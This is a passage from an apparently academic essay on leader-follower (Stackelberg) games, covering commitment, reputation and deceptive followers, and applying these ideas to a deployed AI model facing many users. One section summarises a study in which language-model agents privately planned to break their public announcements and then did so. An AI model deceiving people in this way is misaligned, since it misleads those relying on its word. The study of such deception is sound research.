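The seller's best commitment is to provide good service half the time, which is much harder to check than a fixed action. If the seller secretly provides good service only 45% of the time and customers still buy, it earns an average of 2.55 per sale instead of 2.5, and each customer gets an average of 0.9 instead of 1.

An honest seller's record over *n* purchases has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, so a gap of five percentage points equals two standard errors only after 400 purchases. By then, the cheating seller has earned an extra 20 units and its customers have lost 40. A seller that cheats less earns more in total. If it provides good service 49% of the time, it earns only 0.01 more per sale, but the gap takes 10,000 purchases to reach two standard errors, and by then the seller has earned an extra 100 units.

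A promise of good service on every visit is easier to check, because a single bad visit disproves it. A seller that broke this promise 5% of the time would first do so, on average, on the twentieth visit. If customers believe only promises that they can check this easily, the seller's best option is to guarantee good service, which gives each side 2. The customer therefore gains one unit in this game by distrusting promised odds. The seller could avoid this distrust by letting her examine the device that makes the random choice, as the inspector did with the roulette wheel.

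Even an honest seller has trouble showing customers the odds it has committed to. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a leader who is bound to a mix but can reveal it only through a limited number of past plays. The follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs and responds to the frequencies she has seen. They prove that the leader's best commitment can earn less than it would if the follower saw it exactly, and that the shortfall doesn't vanish as the number of observations grows. This happens when the leader has two actions, its best commitment is a mix, and its payoff drops suddenly if the follower switches. In the quality game, if the seller commits to exactly 50%, about half of all records will show less than that, so about half the customers will stay away and the seller will average about 1.5 instead of 2.5.

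The remedy is to commit to slightly better odds than necessary, by a margin that shrinks as the record gets longer. Muthukumar and Sahai show that the leader's loss then falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. They concentrate on the leader's payoff, but in the quality game the customer gains from the margin. The table assumes that she buys if at least half of the recorded visits were good.

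| Visits on record | Seller's best chance of good service | Seller's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 2.27 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 61% | 2.37 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 56% | 2.43 | 1.13 |
| Exact odds known | 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

The seller has to offer more as the customer can see less. Bagwell's customer gets the opposite result because she knows the seller's payoffs, so she works out what it must have done and disregards the report. The customer in this table relies only on the record.

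In games of pure conflict, the follower's errors can only help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai give an example in which the leader gets 0.5 from a follower who knows the leader's exact odds and 0.75 from one who has seen a single play, and the follower loses the difference. They also prove that a leader's gain from these errors is limited and shrinks as the follower sees more plays.

### Ruling out some actions

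Many real commitments rule out some actions but leave a choice among the rest. A firm that builds a large factory, for example, has not yet decided how much to produce. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, model this by giving the leader a list of sets of actions. The leader publicly picks one set, and then both players choose actions at the same time, the leader only from that set.

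If the sets divide the leader's range into intervals, the leader gets at least its lowest Nash payoff and at most its full leader payoff. With other sets, it can get less than its lowest Nash payoff. Their duopoly example shows both cases. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². The follower's profits below come from applying the same formula to the follower.

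| The leader can commit to... | Leader's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| any exact output | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| less than 1.5, or at least 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| between ⅛ and ⅓, or anything else | 0.33 | 0.081 | 0.185 |

In the third row, a crude commitment gains the leader little but still drives the follower out of the market. The leader would rather produce less than 1.5, but it can't commit to exactly 1.

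The last row is one of two equilibria. The leader could pick "anything else" and hope for the ordinary Nash outcome, but the follower might then expect an output of only ⅛ and produce a lot. The leader's best remaining choice would then be ⅛, as the follower expected. To avoid this, the leader picks the narrow range and earns less than it would have with no power to commit.

In the quality game, a seller that can promise only a minimum chance of good service does as well as one that can promise an exact chance, because it would always provide exactly the minimum. But if the only minimums it can choose are zero, 75% and 100%, it picks 75% and gets 2.25, and the customer gets 1.5. Crude commitments help the follower here, whereas a crude commitment in the duopoly's third row left the follower with nothing.

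### Reputation

A seller with no binding device may still be able to lead if it expects to meet many customers. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) consider one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a committed type who always takes the action he would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player gets at least nearly what that commitment would have earned.

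The proof in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky 2024) limits how many opponents can remain unconvinced. Suppose customers initially think there is a one in a thousand chance that the seller is committed to always providing good service, and the seller does provide it every day. A customer stays away only if she thinks the chance of good service is at most one half. If she stays away and the service is good, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the next customer gives to the seller being committed. Ten doublings would take 0.001 above 1, which is impossible, so at most nine customers stay away. The seller gets 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone else. An uncommitted seller could also provide good service every day, so in equilibrium it must earn at least as much.

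This counting works only if later customers learn the quality of the service even on days when nobody bought. If only buyers learn it, the record stops growing when customers stay away, and the guarantee can fail.

The theorem guarantees a minimum average payoff for the seller but not for its customers. The seller can average 2 or more with any chance of good service from one half to one, and customers then get anything from 1 to 2. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to noisy observation and to reputations for mixed strategies. If customers also think the seller might be a type that provides good service just over half the time, a patient seller can get close to 2.5. Its customers then get close to 1, so reputation alone can give the leader almost the entire gain.

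Reputations can also wear out. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson in which customers observe the seller's behaviour imperfectly. Once customers are nearly sure of the seller, one bad visit hardly changes their minds, so an opportunistic seller occasionally provides one. These lapses recur, and customers eventually learn what kind of seller it is. If customers can see only recent behaviour, a reputation can instead go through cycles. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, the long-lived player exploits its opponents whenever its visible record is clean, which is when they trust it most, and then gradually regains their trust.

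### A deployed model as a leader

A model that a developer deploys unchanged to many users fits the theory quite well, because it faces a long series of people, most of whom care mainly about their own conversation. In one respect it is more reliable than an ordinary seller. Its weights are frozen, so it cannot learn from earlier conversations that the public now trusts it and that a lapse would do little damage to its reputation. It resembles Muthukumar and Sahai's leader, who is bound to a fixed strategy that others learn from samples.

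However, each user sees only a few of those samples. Published logs would let users combine them, moving everyone from the top of the table above towards the bottom. In the quality game, this would help an honest seller and hurt the customer. Logs help customers mainly by exposing a seller that breaks its promise, and for this they must be representative. Suppose half of all visits are logged, and the seller provides good service on half of those and on none of the others. The logs are consistent with its promise, so everyone buys. The seller averages 2.75, and customers whose visits are not logged get 0. That is below their security level of 1, which protects a follower only if she replies to what the leader is actually doing.

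Hidden instructions create the same problem. If a company can give the model instructions that users don't see, the same weights can follow different strategies in different products, so users can learn little about one product from records of another. Updates also make old records less informative. If users log 100 interactions between updates and can't assume that the new version behaves like the old one, they never have more than 100 interactions with the current version to judge it by, however long the product has existed.

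Occasional changes can preserve a leader's reputation. Wolitzky reports a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a leader whose type has a small chance of being replaced each period. Customers are never completely sure of this leader, so it always has a reason to prove itself again. Its payoff guarantee then holds throughout the relationship, not just at the start, and weakens only slowly as changes become rarer. For a model, this would apply only if users knew that updates might change its behaviour.

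The behaviour rules a developer publishes are announcements, and their value depends on whether the developer has a record of following them. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a firm that announces what it intends to do before each customer decides. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past, but not its past promises or actions. The firm may be an honest type that keeps its word whenever it can, or an opportunist.

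In one example, good quality is cheap to produce half the time and expensive otherwise. A firm known for always providing good quality would earn 1 in cheap periods and −1 in expensive ones, an average of 0. A firm known for honesty can limit its announcements of good quality to cheap periods, so it averages 0.5 and its customers average 1. Without commitment, the firm and its customers both get 0.

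The theorem requires that any action might sometimes be impossible, and that the firm usually knows in advance which actions will be. If every action is always possible, there are equilibria in which the firm gains nothing from its reputation. The firm can also do worse when customers have more information. In one example, customers see every past action and announcement, not just whether the firm kept its word, and the firm gets strictly less than its commitment payoff. So a simple public record of broken promises may support a commitment better than complete logs.

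### Agents that announce, and agents that show their code

Recent experiments suggest that an AI agent's honesty in one setting is weak evidence of its honesty in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier language models play six repeated games in groups. Before each action, every agent wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate from almost all its announcements in another. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to do so, in over 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which created differences in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A customer in the quality game who mistook a non-binding announcement of good service for a binding one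 would buy and get 0.

An agent can also let others read the program that will choose its actions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's code before it acts. The best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, so an AI assistant might be able to check a seller's program for a customer who can't read code. The seller would have to actually run that program, and it would need to be much simpler than a large language model, whose weights nobody can read in this way.

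Such transparency doesn't always benefit the players. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also enable new threats and leave the players worse off. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) finds that simple programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other's code. Its authors expect the same of frontier language models but have not yet shown it. They also call this cooperation collusion, which it would be if the programs were setting prices. In the earlier price example, two sellers who could trust each other to charge 6 instead of 4 would cut their customers' surplus from 64 to 36.

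## What each side knows and learns about the other

The seller in the quality game promises good service exactly half the time because it knows that staying away is worth 1 to the customer. The argument that an AI leader would take the whole gain makes a similar assumption in its fourth premise, that the AI knows the payoffs of the person who replies. A seller that doesn't know the customer's payoffs has to guess how good a promise she needs, and it may promise more than that.

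### Customers the seller can't tell apart

Suppose some customers have a better alternative than others. Easy customers get 1 from staying away, as before, and choosy customers get 1.5. Both get 2 from good service and 0 from bad, so an easy customer buys if the chance of good service is at least 50%, and a choosy customer buys if it is at least 75%.

If the seller promises good service 75% of the time, everyone buys and it gets 2.25 per customer. If it promises 50%, it gets 2.5 from each easy customer but only 0.5 from each choosy one, because choosy customers don't buy and the seller still pays for good service half the time. When a share *f* of customers are easy, the lower promise gives the seller an average of 0.5 + 2*f* per customer, so it chooses 75% whenever *f* is below 87.5%. Easy customers then get 1.5, a gain of 0.5.

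This gain is an information rent, which a player gets because the other side doesn't know her payoffs. It disappears once the seller can tell the customers apart, because the seller then promises 50% to the easy ones and 75% to the choosy ones.

| Share of easy customers | Can the seller tell them apart? | Seller | Easy customer | Choosy customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
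| 50% | yes | 2.375 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | no | 2.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | yes | 2.475 | 1 | 1.5 |

When half the customers are easy, the seller's knowledge of each customer's type lowers the average customer's payoff by 0.25 and raises the seller's by 0.125. When 90% are easy, the easy customers have no rent to lose. Nobody is worse off, and the seller gains because it can now attract the choosy customers too. An easy customer's rent therefore depends on the mix of customers.

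The seller can't make up for what it doesn't know about its customers by offering both promises and letting them pick, since everyone who buys would pick the 75% promise. It needs information about the individual customer. An AI seller might get this from her messages or purchase history, and the rent would then disappear.

### A small error in the estimate

A seller that knows a customer fairly well may still be slightly wrong about her. Suppose it believes that staying away is worth 1 to her when it is worth 1.01. If it promises 50%, she stays away and the seller gets 0.5, less than it would have earned without a commitment. If it promises 51%, she buys and the seller gets 2.49. The seller loses about 2 by promising slightly too little, but almost nothing by promising slightly too much.

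This is a practical consequence of the instability that Bulinski and colleagues found in optimal mixed commitments. They study a follower who is exactly indifferent and don't model a leader with wrong information. But if the follower is indifferent only according to the leader's estimate, a tiny error in that estimate can make her strictly prefer the reply that hurts the leader. They also prove the instability for any fixed follower payoffs, as long as the leader's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

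A sensible seller therefore leaves a margin, which goes to the customer. Suppose the seller knows only that the customer's alternative is worth between 1 − *e* and 1 + *e*, with all values equally likely and *e* no larger than 1. Raising the promise by one percentage point costs the seller 0.01 and brings in a further 1/*e* percent of customers, each worth 2 to it. This is worth doing until everyone buys, so the seller promises good service with probability (1 + *e*)/2. Customers get 1 + *e*, and their alternatives are worth 1 on average, so the average customer gains *e*. Halving the seller's uncertainty therefore halves the average customer's gain. If *e* is 0.2, the seller promises good service with probability 60%, and the average customer gains 0.2.

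A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs doesn't always leave the follower a rent. In the game of Chicken, the follower gets 1 if it gives way and 0 if it mobilises. The leader could misjudge each of these payoffs by nearly half a unit and still predict the follower's reply correctly, so it has no reason to concede anything.

### Learning from what she accepts

A leader can learn about a follower's preferences by making offers and watching which ones she takes. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, study a leader that can pay the follower in several goods, such as apples and bananas, without knowing how she weighs them against each other. Each acceptance or refusal can rule out some of the possible weights. The leader learns only from offers the follower might refuse, since she would accept an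 offer that gives her more of everything whatever her weights.

The paper proves that one of its methods for choosing offers eventually finds the best payment for the leader if the game goes on forever. It describes the outcomes as mutually beneficial, but that payment only makes the follower indifferent between the action the leader wants and what she would have done unpaid.

In the quality game, a seller could first promise 50% and then halve the possible range of the customer's threshold with each offer. After ten offers, it would know her threshold to within about a tenth of a percentage point. This assumes that she judges each offer on its own, as the follower does in Srisawad and colleagues' model. A customer who realised that her answers would determine later offers might refuse some she would otherwise accept.

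### Followers who hold out

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a poacher gains by hiding his payoffs from a defender. The defender can patrol one of two conservation areas at a time, and the poacher chooses one to attack. Depending on black-market prices, a successful attack on area 1 is worth either 3 or 1 to the poacher. If it is worth 3, the defender's best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher 0 and the defender 0.5. If it is worth 1, the defender patrols each area half the time and gets 0. When the price is high, the poacher therefore does better by acting as if it were low. The defender then patrols area 1 only half the time, and the poacher's expected payoff from attacking it rises from 0 to 1.

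In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), by Gan, Guo and colleagues, a defender has one guard to protect two targets. An attacker who gets through gains 3 at target A and 1 at target B, and the defender loses 1 in either case. Against an honest attacker, the guard covers A three quarters of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 0.75 and the defender expects to lose 0.25. If the attacker behaves as though the targets were equally valuable, the guard splits its time evenly. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 from attacking A, and the defender expects to lose 0.5. The paper proves that in security games of this kind, the attacker's best deception leads the defender to the strategy that maximizes the defender's worst-case payoff, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker.

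Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, give the general rule for games with finitely many actions. By acting on false payoffs, the follower can lead a learning leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its security level, and to no other. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The follower picks an outcome and plays her part in it whenever the leader makes the matching commitment.
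2. To any other commitment, she gives the reply that is worst for the leader. The leader can then get at most its security level by committing to something else.
3. If the chosen outcome gives the leader at least that much, it has no reason to look further.

The leader might detect the follower's deception if no set of payoffs could explain such hostile replies. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can reach the same outcomes with replies that fit a single set of false payoffs, and that a computer can find these payoffs quickly.

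In the quality game, the seller can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, its security level, by always providing bad service. If the customer acts as though staying away were worth 2 to her, she buys only when good service is certain, so the seller commits to good service every time and each side gets 2. The customer's gain rises from 0 to 1, and the seller's share of the total gain falls from 100% to 50%. With the levy on good service, the same pretence raises her payoff from 0.5 to 1, which is her Nash payoff and the most she can get.

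In Birmpas and colleagues' example, with one payoff set to 0.1, an honest follower gets 0.1 and the leader gets 0.9. If the follower pretends to have different payoffs, it gets 1 and the leader gets 0.

A follower who holds out has in effect committed to a rule for reacting to the leader. In the output game, if the follower will produce 6 whatever the leader does, and the leader learns this, the leader's best output is 3. The follower then takes over the leader's role and earns 18, while the leader earns 9.

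A follower who misrepresents her payoffs can also help both sides. Suppose two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader does too, and each gets −2. Gan and colleagues point out in their paper on poachers that if the follower convinces the leader that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to the follower, the leader will commit to cooperating, and each gets −1.

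This works if the leader must commit to a fixed action. If the leader can randomize, the follower's claim is too generous. The leader would cooperate only half the time, which is enough to make a follower with the payoffs she claims cooperate, and she would end up with −2 again. She does better to claim that mutual cooperation is worth exactly 0 to her, the same as defecting alone. She then cooperates only if the leader is certain to, so the leader commits to cooperating and each gets −1.

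### How a leader can respond

The leader can also commit to a policy that fixes in advance how it will treat each kind of follower it appears to face. For example, the defender can tell the poacher that if he behaves like a low-price poacher, it will patrol each area about half the time, tilting slightly towards area 1 so that a genuine low-price poacher prefers area 2. A high-price poacher who wants to pass for a low-price one must then attack area 2 as well, which isn't worth his while. The tilt lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005 when the price really is low and restores its payoff to 0.5 when the price is high. Finding the best policy of this kind is much harder than finding an ordinary commitment. Gan and Xu's group show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can find even a good approximation in general.

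Being more patient than its customer also helps a seller learn what she needs. Suppose the seller thinks she needs either a 50% or a 100% chance of good service, and tests her by promising 60%. If she really needs 50%, accepting gives her 1.2 now and 1 on every later visit, while refusing gives her 1 now and 2 on every later visit, so she refuses. But if the seller repeats the test many times before it settles on a promise, she loses 0.2 each time and waits longer for her reward. A customer who values each visit 10% less than the one before would give up pretending to need 100% if the test lasted 18 visits. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work that uses such a difference in patience to draw honest replies from a follower who discounts the future. The paper itself studies the opposite case, in which the follower is more patient.

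Holding out also works only if the seller is learning about this customer in particular. If it sets one promise for everyone from pooled data, a customer who refuses 60% loses 0.2 and hardly affects later promises. A seller that learns about each customer separately can take away the rent that easy customers get because choosy ones exist, but it also lets each customer's refusals change the promises she gets later. If the seller already knows from some other source that staying away is worth only 1 to her, it can keep its promise at 50% and wait for her to give in.

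### What the leader's own move gives away

If the leader is better informed than the follower, its commitment can reveal what it knows. In Gal-Or's model, the leader produces less to make demand look weak, but the follower can still work out the leader's information from the leader's output unless that information is worthless.

A version of the output game shows why a leader with private information may have to produce less than it would if the follower had the same information. Suppose the price is *a* minus total output, where *a* is equally likely to be 12, 11 or 10, and only the leader knows which. If the follower also knew *a*, the leader would produce *a*/2. But if the follower expected this output when it didn't know *a*, a leader facing 12 could produce 5.5 and make the follower believe *a* was 11. The follower would then produce less, and the leader would earn 20.6 instead of 18.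 To be believed, a leader that really faces 11 must produce at most 4, so that a leader facing 12 wouldn't gain by copying it. Likewise, a leader facing 10 produces 3.17 so that one facing 11 wouldn't gain by copying it.

| *a* | Leader's output if the follower knows *a* | Leader's output if it doesn't | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Follower's profit if it knew *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
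| 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 12.25 | 7.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.17 | 10.83 | 11.66 | 6.25 |

The follower works out *a* correctly in all three cases, so it loses nothing by not knowing it at the start. When demand is weakest, the follower earns more than the leader, and more than the 11.11 it would earn if both firms knew *a* and chose at the same time. The leader would rather prove the value of *a* to the follower, since it would then earn 15.13 when *a* is 11 and 12.5 when *a* is 10.

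Averaged over the three cases, the leader still does better here, with 14.3 against 11. In some cases Gal-Or's follower earns more than the leader, but that does not show that it earns more than it would under simultaneous play.

### Followers who learn from past rewards

The followers so far work out their best reply from what they know about the leader. Other followers repeat whatever has paid well. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, cite evidence that most advertisers bidding on the search engine Bing behave roughly in this way. Theorists describe such followers with a few standard rules:

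- A learner's regret is what her best single action would have earned if she had played it in every round, minus what she actually earned. A rule is no-regret if her average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.
- A mean-based rule almost never plays an action whose total past reward is well below another's. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based.
- A no-swap-regret rule meets a stricter test. For each action, it looks only at the rounds in which the learner played that action, and no other action would have done noticeably better in those rounds.

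Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader facing any no-regret learner can get nearly its leader payoff or more per round, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the learner, who gradually moves towards that reply. The learner doesn't have to see the commitment or believe any announcement, so learning can replace the trust that the third premise requires.

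The leader can't get more than its leader payoff if the learner has only two actions, if the game is one of pure conflict, or if the learner uses a no-swap-regret rule. The customer in the quality game has two actions, so the seller can average at most 2.5. The seller can reach 2.5 in a way that hurts the customer, by giving good service for the first half of a long relationship and bad service for the rest. A mean-based customer builds up a lead for buying in the first half and uses it up in the second, so she keeps buying to the end. The seller averages 2.5 and she averages 1, compared with the 1.5 she would have averaged if she had stopped buying when the service changed.

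With three actions, the leader can do better still. Deng and colleagues give this game, here with one small payoff set to 0.01:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's best commitment is to play Top and Bottom equally often, which gives both players 0. Suppose the leader instead plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. A mean-based learner plays Left at first, because Left has had a slightly higher payoff than the other actions. Soon after the switch, Left's total payoff falls below zero and the learner moves to Right, whose total is exactly zero. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total fell so far in the first half that it recovers only at the very end. The leader therefore averages nearly 1.

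The learner still gets about 0, as she would under the best commitment, so the leader's extra profit doesn't leave her worse off than commitment would. But a follower who replied well to the leader's current play would have averaged about 0.5. Her regret is close to zero because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. A no-swap-regret rule would have prevented the mistake, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round when she played Right.

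Learning can also deprive a buyer of her information rent. In Braverman and colleagues' example, a buyer's value for an item is random each round, and is ¼ half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. A seller that must pick one price earns an average of 0.25 a round whether it charges ¼, ½ or 1, but the buyer's average surplus is 0.25, 0.125 or 0 respectively.

Now suppose the buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value. The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and then charges 1.

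- When her value is 1, she buys throughout.
- When it is ½, the surplus she built up while the item was free lasts exactly to the end, so she also buys throughout, and averages zero.
- When it is ¼, she buys until two thirds of the way through.

The seller earns 0.333 a round and the buyer's surplus is 0.125. By offering more options, the seller can collect nearly the whole 0.5 that the item is worth to the buyer on average. The same selling scheme works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know anything about the buyer's. An AI facing this kind of learner could therefore take nearly the whole gain without the knowledge it has under the fourth premise.

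Braverman and colleagues note that the buyer can't know in the middle of the game whether the high prices will last, so it would be hasty to call her foolish.

A learning buyer protects herself only partly by never bidding above her value. In the example, a seller facing such a buyer can still earn 0.292 a round, more than any fixed price brings in. The seller's exploitation still leaves the buyer with 0.167 a round, more than she would get at a fixed price of ½ or 1.

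Braverman and colleagues also construct a rule for the buyer under which the seller can earn no more than it would from the best fixed price. She compares her results with what she would have earned by acting as though her value were lower. In the example, when her value was ½, she averaged zero but would have averaged 0.167 by stopping at the same point as when her value was ¼.

A follower can also be vulnerable because she is optimistic about actions she has rarely tried. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each action's average past reward, larger the less often she has tried it, and picks the action with the highest total. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) describes a leader that first makes one action pay well for such a follower, then switches to a strategy that exploits her while she keeps choosing that action, because its average reward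 takes time to fall. The paper proves that in games with suitable payoffs, the leader earns more than its leader payoff if the follower keeps choosing the action long enough.

The leader in these simulations knows both players' payoffs and the follower's records. In randomly generated matrix games, it did worse on average than an ordinary committed leader. In a game built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, it gained about 55,000 units over 200,000 rounds. But a follower that tested for sudden changes in its rewards escaped within three rounds, and the leader then lost about 500 units.

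| Follower's rule | Can a leader get more than its leader payoff? |
|---|---|
| Replies optimally to the commitment | No |
| Mean-based | Yes, in some games where she has three or more actions |
| No-swap-regret | No |
| UCB | Yes, in some games |
| UCB with a test for sudden changes | It failed to in Kocabay and colleagues' simulation |

The rules that protect a learner stop the leader from getting more than its leader payoff, but they don't give the learner a larger share of the gain from commitment. In the quality game, a no-swap-regret customer still ends up with 1 when the seller promises good service half the time. A customer who refuses to buy unless the seller promises good service every time gets 2, because the seller never finds out how little she would have accepted.

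## How people respond to leaders, human and artificial

The fifth premise of the argument about AI leaders is that people choose their best reply even when it is only slightly better than the alternative. In the quality game, for example, the customer buys for a gain of 0.02 when the seller promises good service 51% of the time. Economists have tested this premise for four decades, mostly in experiments where two people divide a small sum of money.

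### Take it or leave it

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses the offer. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer is the leader because he commits to a division first. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount he can and keep the rest.

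In the simultaneous version, the responder writes down the lowest offer she will accept before she sees the actual offer, and any division can be an equilibrium. For example, if she writes 30% and the proposer offers 30%, neither gains by changing. As in the game of Chicken, the proposer's gain from leadership therefore depends on which equilibrium would otherwise have occurred. A simpler benchmark is the zero that both get without a deal, and compared with that, the proposer in theory gets almost 100% of the gain.

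Real proposers keep much less. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. In the first such experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, a responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Responders refuse lower offers more often, and *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

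A selfish proposer who knew that responders often refuse low offers wouldn't offer the minimum. If more than half of responders refuse an offer of 20%, that offer earns him less than 40% of the money on average, while an equal split that everyone accepts earns him 50%. The average offer of 40% is therefore weak evidence that proposers are generous. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that researchers usually attribute it to both fairness and fear of refusal. Fear of refusal alone would protect a responder from a leader who didn't care about her.

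The predicted offer falls only slightly as the stakes rise, by less than 6 percentage points from the smallest sums in the data (a tiny fraction of a country's annual income per head) to the largest (17.6% of it). Responders refuse less often when more money is at stake. The average offer also varies a lot between studies, from 26% among 21 people in Peru to 51% among 11 people in Japan.

Even with practice, responders don't seem to become the money-maximisers that the theory assumes. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2025) combines data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones.

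Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments in which the responder learned only the odds of different offers, not the offer itself. Those experiments would have been closer to the seller's half-and-half promise.

### What a refusal costs the seller

Refusing hurts the leader more, relative to what the follower gives up, in the quality game than in the ultimatum game. A responder who refuses 1 out of 10 gives up 1, and the proposer loses 9. A customer who refuses a promise of 51% gives up 0.02, and the seller loses 2, with its payoff falling from 2.49 to 0.49.

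Only a few customers need to behave this way to change the seller's best promise. Suppose a share *r* of customers refuse any promise that gives them less than 40% of the joint gain, and the rest buy whenever buying is better for them. To get everyone to buy, the seller must promise good service 87.5% of the time, which gives the customer 1.75 and the seller 2.125. If it promises 51% instead, it earns 2.49 − 2*r* on average. The more generous promise earns the seller more when *r* is above about 18%.

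Like the easy customers earlier, customers who would accept a negligible gain then get an information rent because others would refuse so little.

### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

The ultimatum game gives the follower only two replies. *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, tested the case that gave leadership games their other name, two firms choosing output. The price was 30 minus total output and each unit cost 6 to make. This is the earlier output game with every quantity doubled and every profit multiplied by four, so theory predicts the following:

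| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Leader commits | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |

When Huck and colleagues matched participants with a new partner each round, leaders produced about 10 units on average and followers about 8. A follower facing a leader who produces 10 units would earn the most by producing 7. At these averages, the follower's extra unit lowers its own profit from 49 to 48 and the leader's from 70 to 60, which is less than the 64 the leader would have earned in simultaneous play. Buyers still gained, because total output was higher than when both firms chose at once.

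A follower's profit changes very little near its best reply, so a small departure costs it almost nothing, while the leader bears the full effect of the lower price. This is true of graded choices in general, and it makes the fifth premise especially fragile there. In the original output game, where the leader commits to 6 and earns 18, a follower known to copy the leader's output whatever it was would do much better than one known to best-reply. The leader would then commit to 3 and each firm would earn 18, so the follower would double its profit of 9 at no cost to the leader. (Buyers would pay for this, since the price would rise from 3 to 6.)

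Followers can also depart from their best replies when the leader has done nothing greedy. In *Competing for market shares*, Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019) ran a contest with 120 students in Innsbruck. Each player could invest up to 144 talers, and the two divided a prize of 144 talers in proportion to their investments. Fifty talers were worth one euro. In theory, commitment makes no difference in this symmetric contest, since each player should invest 36 talers and earn 36 whether they move together or in turn.

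| Average earnings in talers | One round | Twelve rounds with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, every player | 36 | 36 |
| Both choose at once | 38.4 | 28.2 |
| Leader | 11.2 | 27.1 |
| Follower | 44.5 | 39.8 |

In the single round, followers earned four times as much as leaders, and leaders earned less than a third of what players earned when both chose at once. In theory this can't happen, because a leader who invests 36 gets 36 from a follower who replies optimally. But only three of the 40 leaders invested close to that amount, between 30 and 42.

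Of the 40 leaders, 28 invested less than 36, which Hörtnagl and colleagues interpret as an invitation to keep both investments low. These leaders invested about 8 on average, and their followers about 49. The best reply to 8 is about 26, so the followers invested more than was in their own interest. A wish to come out ahead fits this behavior better than a wish to punish unfairness, because the leaders had just made a friendly move.

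Leaders who invested more than 36 did worse than those who invested less. These higher-investing leaders put in 86 on average and their followers 79, so both lost money. At those averages, the follower would have earned about 8 talers with its best reply, an investment of about 25, but it lost 14. The follower's overinvestment cost it roughly 21 talers and the leader about 32.

Other contest experiments disagree on who benefits from the order of moves. Hörtnagl and colleagues report that Fonseca's experiment found no advantage for either side when the players were equal, and some advantage for the leader when they were not. Weimann and colleagues changed the rules to favour the leader, but followers still earned more because they punished aggressive leaders and exploited cooperative ones.

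### Extortion

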